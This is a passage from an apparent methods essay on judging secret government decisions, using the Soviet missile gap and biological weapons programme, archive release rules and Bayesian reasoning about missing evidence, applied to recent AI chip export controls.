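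Satellite photographs and a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, then changed the estimates. In May 1961 a report from Penkovsky described the missile gap as a hoax. In June the agencies still disagreed widely. The Army and Navy put current Soviet strength at "a few" launchers, while the Air Force put it at 120 or more. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the likeliest deployment areas. They concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model, so reading the low numbers as a sign of restraint would have been another mistake.

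Wohlstetter (1974) argued that Americans expected a missile gap for about three years, then underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. So we can't conclude from the missile gap that hidden evidence always makes a rival look too strong.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. President Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969. An analyst in 1978 might have seen the treaty as a stag hunt in which the great powers had all chosen restraint.

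The Soviet government expanded its programme after signing, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The United States publicly raised the possibility of an accident at a military laboratory in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American accusation was true, but outsiders had reason to be cautious because Washington would have liked to embarrass Moscow whether or not it was true. The United States later claimed that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, based on evidence that many scientists rejected. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible in the 1980s.

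Proof came from people and places that the Soviet authorities no longer controlled. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, so the public learned of the evidence later than they did. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Meselson's team could visit Sverdlovsk. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

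An analyst in the early 1980s who treated the lack of proof as evidence of compliance would have given it too much weight. If a secret programme had only a 10% chance of producing public proof by then, the lack of proof has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers the probability of a programme from 50% to 47%.

Researchers know that the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty, but its leaders' motives are much less clear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in a 1999 memoir that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. If the leaders also believed this, the programme could have come from mistrust. But a former weapons scientist has reason to remember it that way, and some of the military laboratories have never opened to foreign inspectors. More than fifty years after the treaty, researchers still can't say with confidence whether Soviet leaders would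 have ended their programme if inspectors had proved that the United States had ended its own.

### When the files open

The table applies the main release rules to a document written in October 2022, the month of the first broad American chip controls.

| Records | General rule | Earliest general date | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classified papers | Automatic declassification after 25 years, under a 2009 executive order | End of 2047 | Agencies can exempt some material for 50 years or more |
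| Biden White House records | Anyone may request them five years after the president leaves office | January 2030 | A president can restrict some categories for 12 years, and classified papers stay closed |
| UK government papers | Departments transfer them to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old | 2042 | Departments can keep sensitive papers, and intelligence agencies keep most of theirs |
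| Chinese state archives | Open after 25 years, reduced from 30 by a law in force since 2021 | 2047 | Archives can keep papers closed longer on national security grounds |

Intelligence papers often take longer to be released. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the June estimate in the missile table, carries a release stamp from July 2011, fifty years later, and the agency still removed parts of it. The State Department's printed version of the September estimate leaves out whole lines.

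Access to archives in China depends more on practice than on the rule. In 2004 the foreign ministry began opening its files from 1949 to 1965, but it withdrew most of them around 2013, so the chance of seeing a Chinese document can fall over time. The party's central archive, where the records of Politburo debates would be, is closed to ordinary researchers.

AI laboratories' records have no general release date. A company can delete its messages on a fixed schedule, claim legal privilege for advice from its lawyers or cease to exist in a merger. Freedom of information laws cover some of what it sends to a government but usually exempt trade secrets. If a laboratory proposed an export rule by telephone and a government adopted it, the state archive might contain only the final draft. The domestic-interests hypothesis could then look weaker than it should, even after the government had opened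 every file.

### Decisions too recent to judge

Some evidence is missing only because not enough time has passed. Suppose the probability of eventually accepting a rival's offer to pause is 0.8 for a government that wants mutual restraint and 0.2 for one that wants the lead. If a quarter of eventual acceptances come within a year, the likelihood ratio for restraint over the lead when none has come by then is (1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.05), or 0.84. Once enough time has passed for any acceptance to arrive, the ratio falls to 0.25. This is the same formula, with r as the share of eventual answers that should have arrived by now. A researcher who declares after a few months that an offer has failed is applying the 0.25 ratio too early, which overstates the evidence that the government doesn't want restraint.

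The first accounts also tend to come from former officials, because serving officials are rarely free to talk about classified decisions. Some of these former officials left because they had lost the argument, so a researcher might hear three detailed accounts from opponents of a chip rule before hearing one from the person who wrote it.

AI policies can also end before anyone can study their effects. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework for worldwide chip exports, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, days before companies had to comply. Researchers can still study why the Biden administration issued the framework, but they can't observe whether it would have slowed China or how the administration would have responded if it had. The ban on selling the H20 chip to China lasted about three months, but a quick reversal lets researchers compare two decisions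 by the same leaders, if they can find out what changed in between.

### Committing to a judgement in advance

Researchers can guard against adjusting their theories to fit the documents when archives open. One way is to register predictions with a third party beforehand, along with the likelihood ratios they would assign. The table gives an invented example for a government that restricted chip exports.

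| Document | Assurance | Racing | r in 2031 | r in 2049 | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent in 2031 | Ratio if absent in 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet paper on detecting breaches of a pause | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Request for intelligence on how the rival would answer an offer to pause | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Memo rejecting a pause even if the rival proved it had stopped | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.02 | 1.22 |

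Registering a likelihood before reading a document helps guard against hindsight, because people who have found a document easily persuade themselves that they always expected it. Bayes' rule itself gives the same answer whether a researcher writes down the likelihood before or after reading. Registration also makes r explicit, so a colleague who knows the archive can correct it.

But registration can't make a bad estimate good, and it is of little use for speeches the researcher has already read. Real papers rarely match the descriptions registered in advance, so someone other than the researcher should decide whether a half-page note counts as the predicted cabinet paper. The missile estimates show the value of precise forecasts. Because the agencies wrote down numbers and dates, historians can say exactly how wrong the estimates were.

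Researchers need to interview officials before the archives open, because memories fade and witnesses die. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend asking questions in the order of the causal chain and including some about rival explanations. An interviewer studying the chip controls might ask when the official first heard of the idea, then what the official expected China to do, and later which companies had been in touch. An interviewer who asked only about China would hear nothing about lobbying and might conclude that there had been none. Officials could record classified details for a sealed archive. CIA historians did something similar about ten years after the missile gap, when they interviewed Inlow and a colleague and the transcripts stayed secret for decades.

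Publishing transcripts lets other researchers check quotations, but Checkel argues that readers also need to know how the interview shaped the answers. A former official may speak differently to a critic than to a friend. Structured questions don't release officials from secrecy laws, and an official who declines to answer may be hiding something or just obeying the law.

Researchers can also grade their confidence, preferably with separate grades for what happened and why. On Soviet biological weapons, they could now be almost certain that the programme existed and still be unsure whether mistrust drove it. However, a whole range of estimates can be wrong if every number in it depends on the same assumption. In 1960 most agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first ICBM widely, so their ranges were all far too high. A report on a recent AI decision should state which assumption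 would most weaken its conclusions if false, and should record any dissent, as the missile estimates did in their footnotes.

Finally, a researcher can set dates for returning to the case. For the October 2022 controls, sensible dates are January 2030, when requests for Biden's presidential records can begin, and 2048. The first release may be selective, so whoever returns to the case should check which kinds of records are still closed before changing the estimate. If the White House releases its speech drafts in 2030 but keeps its intelligence requests secret, the estimate should barely change.
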